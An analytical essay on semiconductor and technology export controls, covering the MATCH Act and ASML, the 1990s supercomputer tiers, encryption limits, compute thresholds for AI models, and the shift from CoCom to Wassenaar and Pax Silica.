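A lithography machine uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which chipmakers need for the most advanced chips. It also sells older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The best of these, called immersion machines, can still make fairly advanced chips if the factory repeats some steps. The Japanese company Tokyo Electron makes equipment for other stages of production.

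In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to send an EUV machine to China. American officials looked for a way to block the sale under US rules but found that the machine contained too little American content for those rules to apply, so they lobbied the Dutch. During a visit to the White House in July 2019, Prime Minister Mark Rutte reportedly received an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. The Dutch government did not renew the licence, and ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*.

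When the United States restricted its own toolmakers in October 2022, it had no agreement with the Netherlands or Japan. After several months of talks, both governments wrote their own rules. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands began requiring them for the more capable immersion machines that September. Neither government named China as the target. The Dutch trade minister told parliament that the machines could contribute to advanced military systems.

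Tensions returned in October 2023, when the United States claimed control over sales of two older ASML models to advanced Chinese chip factories on the grounds that the machines contained some American content, however little. A year later the Netherlands brought the same models under its own licensing, so ASML had to apply to The Hague instead of Washington. The change made little difference to Chinese buyers. When the United States extended its control over foreign-made tools in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan.

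The main remaining gap is servicing. Lithography and etching machines need constant maintenance, and the Netherlands and Japan still let their companies provide it to advanced Chinese factories. American toolmakers are not allowed to, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains. It says servicing can bring in as much as a quarter of a company's income.

### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, members of both parties introduced a bill to close the gap. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, set out a timetable in its original version:

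| Days after the bill becomes law | What US officials must do |
|---|---|
| At once | Begin asking allied governments to adopt matching controls |
| 60 | List the equipment and the Chinese factories to restrict |
| 90 | Brief Congress on the talks and on possible incentives for allies |
| 150 | Certify that every allied supplier country has complied, or name those that have not |

If an ally did not comply by the deadline, American officials would have to control its companies' exports directly or restrict the use of essential American components in those companies' machines. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards matching controls. They could lift the American controls once the ally complied, but would have to restore them if it later weakened its own.

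The original bill gave the United States a claim over any foreign-made tool that contained controlled American content or a chip presumed to come from American technology, software or equipment. Almost every modern machine contains such a chip. The bill restricted all immersion machines, whatever their performance. For some other equipment, it took account of whether China or another target country already made comparable equipment in high volume.

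ChinaTalk argues that the Act would make chip controls "almost immutable", since a president alone could not withdraw them. The House text is less permanent because it would expire after five years, but it would still last far longer than the 2025 country list for AI chips did.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). In July its supporters tried to attach it and two other bills to the annual defence bill. The Chinese government objected, as Chow reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). In August Semafor reported that the White House opposed the bills too.

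On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to include the three bills in the defence package. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that negotiators had by then weakened the servicing rule, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not face an outright ban. The 150-day deadline remained. As of 5 December the bill was not law.

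The bill's supporters fairly complain of being undercut, since American companies gave up this business in 2022 while their foreign competitors kept part of it. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, the Senate sponsors argue that the present situation "puts American companies last". They can also claim to have tried diplomacy, since talks with the Netherlands and Japan began years ago.

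The Dutch foreign ministry insists that each country should set its own export rules and calls extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". ASML also stands to lose up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The company earned 27 per cent of its revenue in China in 2025, according to *New Momentum, Old Problems* by CSIS, a Washington think tank, and has told investors to expect about 20 per cent in 2026. In early December the Dutch parliament wrote to members of Congress, warning that the MATCH Act could weaken the technological lead it was meant to protect (The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026)). Prime Minister Rob Jetten, standing beside President Emmanuel Macron in Paris, called the proposal "extremely unwise" and then announced a direct appeal to Congress,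 The Hague Insider reports.

In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan both imposed controls beyond those agreed in the Wassenaar Arrangement, so CSIS's further argument that they cannot do so is too strong. CSIS has better evidence for its warning that such changes take time. The Dutch government announced its immersion rules on 8 March 2023, and they took effect 177 days later, on 1 September. Even a willing Dutch government might therefore miss a 150-day deadline, although it could probably meet a 240-day one.

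ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says restrictions would make Chinese companies develop their own tools faster. They might, but China already has a strong incentive to do this and now requires its chip factories to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers. Chinese companies meet only about 1 per cent of the country's lithography needs, according to CSIS. ChinaTalk expects Chinese engineers to take over much of the maintenance, since ASML and Tokyo Electron already employ local staff, but thinks replacement parts would be harder to find. The bill would probably hurt China's advanced chipmaking for some years without stopping it.

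China could also retaliate against the ally instead of the United States. In 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip company in the Netherlands, partly because of American pressure. According to CSIS, China's response disrupted supply chains widely and led to shutdowns at Honda plants in Mexico. A government that adopts American controls may reasonably ask for protection against such losses, but under the House bill officials would only assess possible incentives.

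### When allies complied

Allies have complied more readily when American officials consulted them and identified a specific military danger. The Dutch blocked the EUV sale after a private intelligence briefing, and both the Netherlands and Japan wrote their own rules in 2023 after months of talks. When the United States gave a broad political reason in 1982 and imposed its rule on companies in Europe, its closest allies ordered their companies to disobey it.

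The Toshiba case supports only part of this. Japanese officials heard privately about a sale of obvious military importance but did little for more than a year. They acted once the sale became public and Congress threatened one of Japan's largest companies. The military danger explains why Japan accepted that it had to punish someone, but the timing was probably due to the threat of losing American business.

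Pressure also helped win Dutch and Japanese cooperation on chip tools. Both governments knew in 2023 that the United States might extend its own rules to their companies if the talks failed. It is hard to tell how much of their cooperation came from this threat and how much from persuasion.

In several later cases companies complied even though their governments had not agreed. After the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, it threatened foreign companies that did business there. The European Union barred European companies from complying, but the French oil company Total and many others left Iran anyway. In 2019 the United States threatened the companies laying Nord Stream 2, another Russian gas pipeline to Germany. Riddle, an online magazine about Russia, compared the dispute with that of 1982, but this time the main contractor, Swiss-based Allseas, stopped work at once,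 and Russian ships had to finish the pipeline. In 2020 the United States barred foreign factories that used American tools from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei without a licence, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC soon stopped supplying it.

These cases show that companies may obey a rule their governments reject. For Total, losing access to American banks and customers would have been far worse than losing its business in Iran. The European ban on compliance posed little threat because governments rarely enforced it, whereas in 1982 the British and French governments gave direct orders to named companies. The United States can therefore often get what it wants without an ally's consent, at least for a while. Nephew calls recent European compliance "relatively brittle" and doubts that American economic dominance will last indefinitely.

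ChinaTalk expects the MATCH Act to cause less trouble than the pipeline sanctions, because the allies have had years of warning and the bill threatens particular companies, whereas Europeans regarded Soviet gas as vital to their energy security. It also argues that the Dutch and Japanese have implicitly accepted American jurisdiction by letting the United States use its rules to stop smuggling through other countries. This last argument is weak, because the Dutch decision in 2024 to take over the licensing of two ASML models suggests that they accept many of the restrictions but want to administer them themselves. If the bill passes, ASML will probably comply, because its machines depend on American components, but the Dutch government may then cooperate less on the next set of controls.

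An ally's ability to resist also depends on what its companies physically hold. France could order Dresser France to ship compressors because they were in a French factory. A French order could not have turned Anthropic's models back on in June 2026. But a European government could order the owner of a local data centre to keep using its AI chips, even if the US government objected.

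## Why technical thresholds had to keep moving

An export control can fail even if every ally complies, because its technical limit can go out of date. This happened to the closest precedent for the AI country tiers of 2025. In October 1995, President Clinton announced that the United States would sort all countries into four groups for access to powerful computers. Over the next decade, officials kept raising the limits and finally replaced the unit of measurement.

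### Four groups of countries

The United States rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. A fixed formula calculated each machine's score from its design, mostly from the speed of its processors. The formula did not account for how quickly the machine could fetch data from memory, so two machines with the same score could perform very differently on real work.

In 1992 exporters needed a licence for any computer above 195 MTOPS, and by 1994 the limit was 1,500, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*. By 1995 officials were saying that laptops had the power of earlier supercomputers. Clinton's spokesman, Mike McCurry, suggested treating countries differently because "London is not like dealing with Baghdad", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton to Ease Export Rules on Computers*. The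 Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) put the four groups into law in January 1996:

| Tier | Main members | Initial terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Mexico, Australia, New Zealand | No licence for any computer |
| 2 | South America, South Korea, much of South-East Asia, Poland, Hungary, South Africa | Licence above 10,000 MTOPS |
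| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, the rest of the Middle East | Licence above 2,000 MTOPS for military or weapons-related buyers, and above 7,000 for everyone |
| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | Virtual embargo |

The export limits on computers rested partly on a market forecast. According to the White House's *Export Controls on Computers*, officials expected computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to be on general sale within two years, and they thought many important military uses began at about 10,000.

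GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) lists six criteria for assigning countries to tiers: weapons programmes of concern, membership of non-proliferation groups, the quality of export controls, relations with the United States, United Nations sanctions and past licensing. Countries could move up. Poland started in the second tier, much as it would in 2025, but the White House promoted it in July 1999 along with Hungary, the Czech Republic and Brazil. Bulgaria went from the third tier to the first in 2006, after improving its export controls. The 2025 rule for AI chips described no comparable route.

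### Ten years of revisions

The limits rose five times before the change of measure:

| Announced | Tier 2 limit (MTOPS) | Tier 3 limit, military buyers | Tier 3 limit, civilian buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 20,000 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 33,000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | None (merged with tier 1) | 85,000 | 85,000 |
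| January 2002 | None | 190,000 | 190,000 |
| February 2006 | None | 0.75 weighted teraflops | 0.75 weighted teraflops |

The limit of 2002 was nearly a thousand times that of 1993, as GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) points out.

Congress had tried to slow these changes. After 1996, American computers exported without a license turned up at a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory and a Chinese military research institute. An IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty over the Russian sales and paid an $8.5 million fine. A November 1997 law required exporters to notify the government before selling a computer above a set performance level to a tier 3 country, and gave Congress six months to review any increase in that level.

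Increases in the notification level went through a six-month review, which was a long time in the computer market. The level rose to 6,500 MTOPS on 23 January 2000, and nine days later the White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (2000) announced another increase, to 12,500. That increase was due to take effect on 14 August, but on 3 August the administration announced a further rise to 28,000. Congress then shortened the review to 60 days.

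### How ordinary machines reached the limits

In 1996 a Chinese military buyer needed a licence for a computer above 2,000 MTOPS. In July 1999 the White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (1999) predicted that a single commercial chip would pass that level within months. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that by August 2000 the fastest mass-market chip scored between 3,000 and 4,000, and that a 6,100-MTOPS chip was due that autumn. A server with four of the new chips would reach about 24,000 MTOPS, above the existing limit for civilian buyers in tier 3. The administration raised the limit to 28,000, just above the 26,000 it expected from eight-processor machines early the next year.

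Buyers could also import a machine below the limit and add processors later. GAO asked for evidence that countries of concern had done this illegally, but government agencies had none.

Clusters were harder to control because none of their parts crossed the limit. A laboratory could buy ordinary computers, connect them with a fast network, and use software to run parts of a problem on all of them at once. By May 1999 engineers had built clusters from readily available components that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the administration set for tier 3 fifteen months later. A research centre in India, a tier 3 country, already had a cluster. GAO concluded that the control system was ineffective, and quoted an analysis from the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, according to which ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

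Ten days before Clinton left office, the White House's *Export Controls on High Performance Computers* (2001) conceded that there were "no meaningful or effective control measures for computer hardware". The administration wanted to drop most of the limits, including those for tier 3, but the 1997 law required it to keep using MTOPS. The administration instead merged the first two tiers, which gave countries such as South Korea unlimited access.

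That concession may have gone too far. Officials at the Los Alamos laboratory told GAO that running a cluster was harder than building one, because without a manufacturer's software the staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand. In October 2001 a Defense Department analysis found that clusters did not match a single high-performance machine. The State Department still thought clusters had made the controls unworkable. Both views have some merit, because clusters work well on problems that split into separate parts but poorly when those parts must constantly exchange data.

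This defence of the old controls hardly applies to AI, because developers train frontier models on huge clusters anyway. The AI chip rules of 2025 and 2026 add up the processing power of many chips, which avoids the 1990s mistake of judging each machine separately. But they count only chips advanced enough to be controlled, so officials still have to set a threshold for individual chips.

### A new measure in 2006

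By 2006 the MTOPS formula was overrating ordinary computers. It counted the short calculations that cheap chips performed for video and sound, which could double a machine's score without making the machine better at scientific work. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of new formula for calculating computer performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with a count of 64-bit calculations, the kind that weapons simulations need. The new unit was the weighted teraflop, a trillion such calculations per second multiplied by a weight for the type of machine.

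The weight was 0.9 for vector computers, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for others. The limit was 0.75, so a vector machine capable of one trillion calculations per second scored 0.9 and needed a licence for China, while an ordinary cluster of the same speed scored 0.3 and did not. An ordinary cluster would have reached the limit only at 2.5 trillion calculations per second. Officials had in effect stopped trying to control common machines to concentrate on specialised ones that few companies made. They chose the limit partly because China already had powerful clusters of its own.

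### Did the government justify the increases?

The 1997 law required the President to explain each increase in the threshold by reporting on foreign availability, military uses and the effect on national security. GAO reviewed these reports and usually found them inadequate.

GAO's criticism began with the original tiers. Officials had concluded from a Stanford University study that they could no longer control computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS, but GAO found no data behind the claim. Officials also could not explain why they had set a limit of 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers if machines twice as powerful were already beyond control. Foreign suppliers were less of a problem than industry suggested, because Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls and tier 3 countries could not readily buy unrestricted machines above 2,000 MTOPS elsewhere. Meanwhile, the number of computer export licences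 fell from 395 in 1995 to 42 in 1997.

The President's report of August 2000 covered only 22 of the 172 known military uses for computers at or below the new export limit. The 2002 increase was based on the assumption that ten companies would soon sell servers of about 190,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), but GAO contacted the companies and found that only one, Unisys, was making such servers. Defence officials admitted that they had based the limit on the market and on what they thought they could control. Computers at or below the limit could meet 98 per cent of the Defense Department's own computing needs.

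The 2002 increase also left the United States with a higher limit than the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement. Their limit was still 28,000, so American companies could sell machines that their competitors needed a licence to export. Wassenaar members agreed to the higher figure that December.

Four years later, officials could not document why they had chosen 0.75 weighted teraflops over other limits. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reported that under that limit, 28 of the 29 computers that had needed licences since 2002 would no longer need one. The Defense Department replied that compiling a full list of military uses was impractical and that computers became obsolete within three to six years. GAO answered that a computer that was obsolete in the United States could still help another country's weapons programme.

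GAO was right that wide availability does not make a computer harmless. But its own 2000 report had shown that a country could assemble much of the restricted computing power from ordinary parts, so stricter limits would have caused only some delay and inconvenience. National security agencies had also found no clear line between civilian and military levels of computing power, which left officials little basis for setting thresholds except what was already on the market.

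### Encryption keys

During the same years, the United States tried to limit the strength of exported encryption. An encryption key is a string of bits, and an eavesdropper can try every possible key. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. In the early 1990s, American companies could easily export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than about 40 bits, while Americans could buy versions with 128-bit keys.

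Faster computers soon made the export version unattractive. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used about 120 workstations to find a 40-bit key from the Netscape browser in eight days. The Clinton administration then allowed 56-bit keys, at first only for companies that promised to add a means for the authorities to recover the keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke a 56-bit key in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000.

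Strong encryption was spreading abroad despite US export controls. Phil Zimmermann's program PGP reached foreign users soon after its release in 1991. The export rules did not cover printed books, so PGP's supporters later published its source code in books, took them to Europe and scanned them into a computer. In January 2000 the United States allowed companies to sell encryption of any key length to most foreign customers after a single technical review, though not to embargoed countries.

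The controls on supercomputers and encryption software failed for different reasons. Companies had to build and ship every supercomputer, so a licence could at least delay the largest sales. Anyone could copy encryption software almost for free, and foreign programmers could write their own from published mathematics. Published AI models spread much as encryption software did.

The weak export versions of encryption software also caused security problems long after the export limits ended. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export keys and that an attacker could make some modern browsers use them. An AI developer that gave allies a weaker hosted model could withdraw it more completely.

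### What a fixed limit on training covers

A threshold like the 10^26 training operations in the 2025 rule on model weights becomes outdated because developers learn to get the same capability from less computation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 200 model evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months.

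At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability halves three times in two years. A capability that took 10^26 operations at the start would then take an eighth as many, or about 1.3 × 10^25, and after four years a sixty-fourth, or about 1.6 × 10^24. A developer who stayed just below 10^26 could by then build a model that would originally have needed about 6.4 × 10^27 operations.

The newest review, by Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, takes its rate from earlier research and puts the halving time at 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a faster estimate for modern models, a sixfold gain each year. The table shows how many operations a developer would need to match the original 10^26 model:

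| Assumed rate | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every 14.3 months | 3.1 × 10^25 | 9.8 × 10^24 |
| Halving every 8.4 months | 1.4 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^24 |
| Halving every 4.5 months | 2.5 × 10^24 | 6.2 × 10^22 |
| Sixfold gain each year | 2.8 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^22 |

Even this range may be too narrow. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year, and Tadepalli notes that sources disagree by an order of magnitude. Progress may also be uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains to the switch to the transformer design behind today's language models and to a better balance between model size and training data. It finds much smaller gains for small models. A threshold could therefore work for several years and then quickly become outdated. But even at the slowest rate in the table, after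 two years it would miss a model with the capability it was originally set to catch.

Efficiency gains also weaken limits on chips. The 2025 rule would have let a company in Warsaw buy 1,700 high-end chips a year without a licence. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, one year's purchase would take about 4.7 years to train a model requiring 10^26 operations. With computing needs halving every eight months, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about seven months after two years of progress, and in less than four weeks after four. *The Closing Window* warns that small, unmonitored clusters could eventually be enough to train dangerous models.

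Meanwhile, training computation for the largest models has risen about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In January 2025, the 10^26 threshold was about double the computation used to train the largest models. If fivefold annual growth continued, the largest models would use about 12 times the threshold after two years and 300 times after four. Officials who wanted to restrict a particular dangerous capability would have to keep lowering the threshold, while those who wanted to restrict only the frontier would have to keep raising it. The computer controls did not have to be lowered in this way, because MTOPS measured a machine's performance and not what a user could achieve with it.

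### Why hosted access ages more slowly

A restriction on a hosted frontier service can avoid much of this revision, because a rule that covers the service also covers any better model the developer later runs on it. *From AGI to ASI* conservatively estimates that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a country left with a two-year-old system would be about a hundredfold behind in effective computing power. The government that controls access therefore keeps its leverage for as long as its developers stay ahead.

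Officials still have to define which services the country tiers cover. The order of June 2026 named two models, so officials would presumably have had to act again when Anthropic released a successor. If they defined the frontier by training computation instead, they would again have to keep adjusting a threshold.

Controlling hosted access is also better at preserving a lead than at stopping a particular ability from spreading. A country refused the best model for finding software vulnerabilities in 2026 may be able to get the same ability from a much cheaper system by 2028. A restriction meant to keep that ability from an adversary therefore becomes outdated almost as fast as a fixed technical threshold. It stays useful longer as a way to rank allies, because an ally needs the newest models to defend its networks against attackers who have them.

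## What changed when members lost the veto: from CoCom to Wassenaar and smaller groups

When American officials changed a threshold, they had to persuade other supplier countries to do the same, or American companies would face different rules from their foreign competitors. Until 1994 they negotiated these changes in CoCom, where any member could block a change to the control list or another member's request to sell. Under its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, members kept the veto over the list but lost the veto over each other's sales.

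### Why CoCom ended

CoCom lost its target in about two years. As communist governments fell in Eastern Europe, members cut the industrial list roughly in half, and in 1992 they invited the countries they had been embargoing to a cooperation forum. By then the Soviet Union had dissolved and Western governments were helping to pay for Russia's recovery, so it made little sense to embargo it.

The United States still wanted to keep arms and sensitive technology from Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, and it wanted members of any new group to consult each other before a sale. The allies were willing to share information but not to let Washington veto their exports. They had tolerated the veto while they and the Americans feared the same adversary, but they did not see Iran as Washington did, and several of them saw China mainly as a market.

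In November 1993 the seventeen members agreed to close CoCom. It ended on 31 March 1994, before they had settled on a replacement, and until they did they kept applying its lists through their national laws. The talks then took more than two years. One obstacle was that the United States wanted Russia in the new group, but only if it stopped selling arms to Iran. In mid-1995 Russia promised to sign no new arms contracts with Iran. It renounced the promise in 2000 but remained a member of the new group.

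Governments announced the new body at the Peace Palace in The Hague in December 1995 and named it the Wassenaar Arrangement, after the nearby town where they had negotiated. According to the Arrangement, 33 founding countries gave final approval in July 1996, and the body began work that September.

### One sale under two sets of rules

Suppose a French company wants to sell a research institute in China a high-grade infrared camera that is on both the CoCom and Wassenaar control lists, and the US government has just refused an American company permission to make the same sale.

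| | CoCom | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | France asks the other members for an exception | France decides alone and need not consult anyone |
| What Washington can do | Object, which blocks the exception | Report its own refusal and lobby the French |
| If France goes ahead | It breaks with the group by invoking its national interest | It notifies the other members afterwards |

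The second column follows from the Arrangement's founding text, the Initial Elements, reprinted in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015). The text makes each member solely responsible for its own export decisions, so one member's refusal does not oblige any other to refuse. Under its rule on undercutting, a member that approves a licence for a transaction "essentially identical" to one that another member has refused in the past three years must notify all the others, preferably within 30 days and at the latest within 60.

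The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, says members are "requested" to give the notice. The founding text is a little firmer, but the difference matters little in practice because the Arrangement is not legally binding.

The camera could therefore reach China before Washington heard about the sale. Other supplier groups are stricter. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, for example, are supposed to consult a government that has refused a sale before approving the same sale themselves.

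Many sales also fall outside the rule. If the American company never applied because it expected a refusal, there is no refusal on record and France does not have to report its sale. Nor does France have to report if the refusal is more than three years old, or if the French camera is different enough not to count as identical. Members report only sales to non-members, so a sale to Russia, which is a member, would not trigger a notice.

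GAO reported in 2002 that the United States was the only Wassenaar member worried about China buying chipmaking equipment, so the Arrangement did nothing to stop China from getting it elsewhere. Under CoCom's rules, Washington could have vetoed such sales. But the allies had refused to carry those rules over, and few might have joined a group that gave Washington a veto over their trade with China. When the United States later wanted to stop sales of Dutch and Japanese machines, it had to negotiate with each government separately.

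### What the common list achieves

Wassenaar works best as a place where technical experts agree on definitions. Governments copy its entries into their own laws, often word for word. Gravity meters, for example, are entry 6A007 on both the American and European Union lists, so a company with factories in both places can usually classify a product once. Singapore and Israel are not members, but they also base their lists largely on Wassenaar's.

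Members grade dual-use items by sensitivity. For the most sensitive, such as stealth materials and advanced radar, they have promised to "exert extreme vigilance", as the Arms Control Association puts it. The promise has had some effect on national rules. The United States stopped allowing these items under several of its licence exceptions, except in limited cases for the European Union, Japan and Canada, according to *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies*. Members also exchange information twice a year on licences for sales to non-members.

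Wassenaar's membership is much wider than CoCom's was. The WTO's table of participating states includes Russia as a founder and India as a later member. India rewrote parts of its national control list to match Wassenaar's before it joined in December 2017, so wanting to join can lead a government to adopt new controls. The drawback of a wider membership is that members want different things. The Arms Control Association found them divided over whether the Arrangement should do more than exchange information.

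### The mistake over intrusion software

In December 2013, Wassenaar members agreed to control the systems that create, deliver or operate "intrusion software", and the technology for developing it. The agreement came after European companies had sold governments programs for spying on dissidents. Members defined intrusion software as software that evades detection or defeats a device's protections to extract data or run an outsider's instructions. They left the software itself uncontrolled, partly because anyone who crossed a border with an infected phone would otherwise have been exporting a controlled item.

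Security researchers use much of the same technology. A researcher in Berlin who finds a flaw in an American product has to tell the manufacturer how an attack would work so that it can fix the flaw, and under the 2013 wording that explanation could have needed an export licence. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard pulled out of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because the controls were difficult to comply with. In May of that year, the US Commerce Department proposed its own version of the rule and received more than 250 comments, most of them critical.

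The department dropped its proposal and went back to Wassenaar. Members narrowed part of the wording in 2016, and in December 2017 they exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. The United States brought the controls into force in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

Members fixed the error, and the final version is much better than the first. But the European Union had applied the flawed text since the end of 2014, and no government could correct the common entry unless all the others agreed. A control on AI models that find software flaws would be just as hard to draft, because defenders and attackers ask such models for much the same help.

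### Russia's veto over the list

Members normally amend the lists once a year, at a plenary meeting in December, after months of technical talks. Each government then has to change its own rules, so the process is slow even when everyone agrees. Removals also need consensus, so a single member can keep an outdated item on the list, as one could in CoCom.

Russia kept its seat in the Wassenaar Arrangement after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The founding text contains no procedure for expelling a member, and Russia could block any attempt to add one. The proceedings are confidential, so outsiders cannot count how many proposals Russia has blocked, but Western officials have blamed it for holding up important new controls. Members have still agreed on some minor changes. Adding frontier model weights to the control list would need Russia's consent, which is hard to imagine while the other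 members are using export controls against its armed forces.

Western members also have a reason to report less. Members tell one another which sales they have refused, and because Russia is a member, those reports could help Russian buyers work out which technologies the West is most worried about and where to try next.

### Matching national controls

Governments that wanted new controls adopted them outside Wassenaar while remaining members. They had a recent model in the measures against Russia, when more than thirty countries adopted similar export restrictions in 2022. In return, the United States exempted those countries from some of its extraterritorial controls.

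Several governments then used the same method for emerging technologies. Spain controlled quantum computers in 2023. France followed in March 2024, Britain in April, Canada in July and the United States in September, with lists that also covered some advanced chip technology. Their definitions of a quantum computer were nearly identical. These computers store information in units called qubits, and the controls started at 34 working qubits if the error rate of a basic two-qubit operation was no more than one in 10,000. Larger machines needed a licence even with higher error rates. The governments could hardly have chosen the same figures independently, but they published no joint agreement and did not explain the thresholds in detail.

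The American version required a licence to export these items to any destination, with an exception for countries that had equivalent controls. The Commerce Department applied the exception item by item, so a country could qualify for quantum computers but not for a particular chipmaking tool. The exception in effect created a country tier that a government could enter by changing its own law.

In September 2025 the European Commission added quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and other items to the European Union's common control list. Member states could then apply the same controls whether or not they had already imposed their own.

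Matching controls have been a reasonable substitute for Wassenaar where only a few countries make the item. Governments can adopt them much faster than members can add an item to the Wassenaar list by consensus, and Russia cannot block them. The controls are also easier to abandon, since each government can repeal its own rule without breaking any agreement. A government that joins has no common forum to challenge a threshold it considers wrong, so its only way to object is to refuse to adopt that threshold.

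### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the United States set up Pax Silica, a new group with the wider purpose of securing the whole AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, software and shipping. Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain, Israel and Singapore also signed the founding declaration, while the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended without signing, according to Particle.news' *U.S. and Partners Sign Pax Silica to Build Trusted AI Supply Chains*. The *Pax Silica Declaration* calls a reliable supply chain "indispensable to our mutual economic security".

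Pax Silica grew quickly, and there has been some confusion about its size because it has issued several texts with different signatories. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the US State Department official who leads it, said that new members would bring the total to 24, according to Tao's *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (2026) in China's state-run *Global Times*. That week nearly three dozen countries signed a separate declaration favouring growth-friendly policies over strict AI regulation (MLex, *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration*, 2026). The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November had far fewer signatories.

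| Text | Date | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | 7 at first, with 24 expected by the end of June 2026 |
| Declaration on AI regulation | June 2026 | Nearly three dozen |
| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | 10 |

The ten countries were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, lists the same ten. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), an early summary of a *Financial Times* report, gives a count of nine.

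The Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) that the newspaper expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign within days. It is unclear whether they did. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), published on 3 December but datelined 17 November, lists only the original ten.

### What the ten agreed to

The signatories of the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity want to protect two categories of assets, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). The first is sensitive technologies, which include goods, software, materials, know-how and manufacturing capabilities whose theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile actor a significant military, intelligence or economic advantage. The second is critical infrastructure,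 which includes ports, energy networks, communications and the digital platforms that coordinate supply chains.

The declaration's categories are too broad for an official in Seoul or Abu Dhabi to use in deciding whether a particular chip needs a licence. CoCom had a list in which a delegate could look up a particular computer. The signatories proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, the adoption of AI, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security, and one of these could eventually draw up a list. For now, they have called for stronger enforcement of national policies, which each government sets for itself.

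The declaration is not legally binding. According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), it creates no trade bans or treaty-like obligations, and any specific measures depend on later decisions by the participants. The European Commission had taken the same view of the original Pax Silica text, according to Tao. CoCom also rested on an informal agreement, but its members had promised to withhold particular goods from particular countries, while the San Francisco signatories have so far promised mainly to cooperate. They affirmed that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all", but did not specify what governments must refuse to sell.

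The funding is also uncertain. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. In August the department invited bids for a cargo-checking system, starting in Panama, that would use cryptographic records and AI to identify suspicious shipments. The department cited funding of up to $50 million, but the public listing showed a total of $0. Applicants had eight days to respond. The system could do more to curb diversion than another declaration would, if the department builds it and other ports adopt it.

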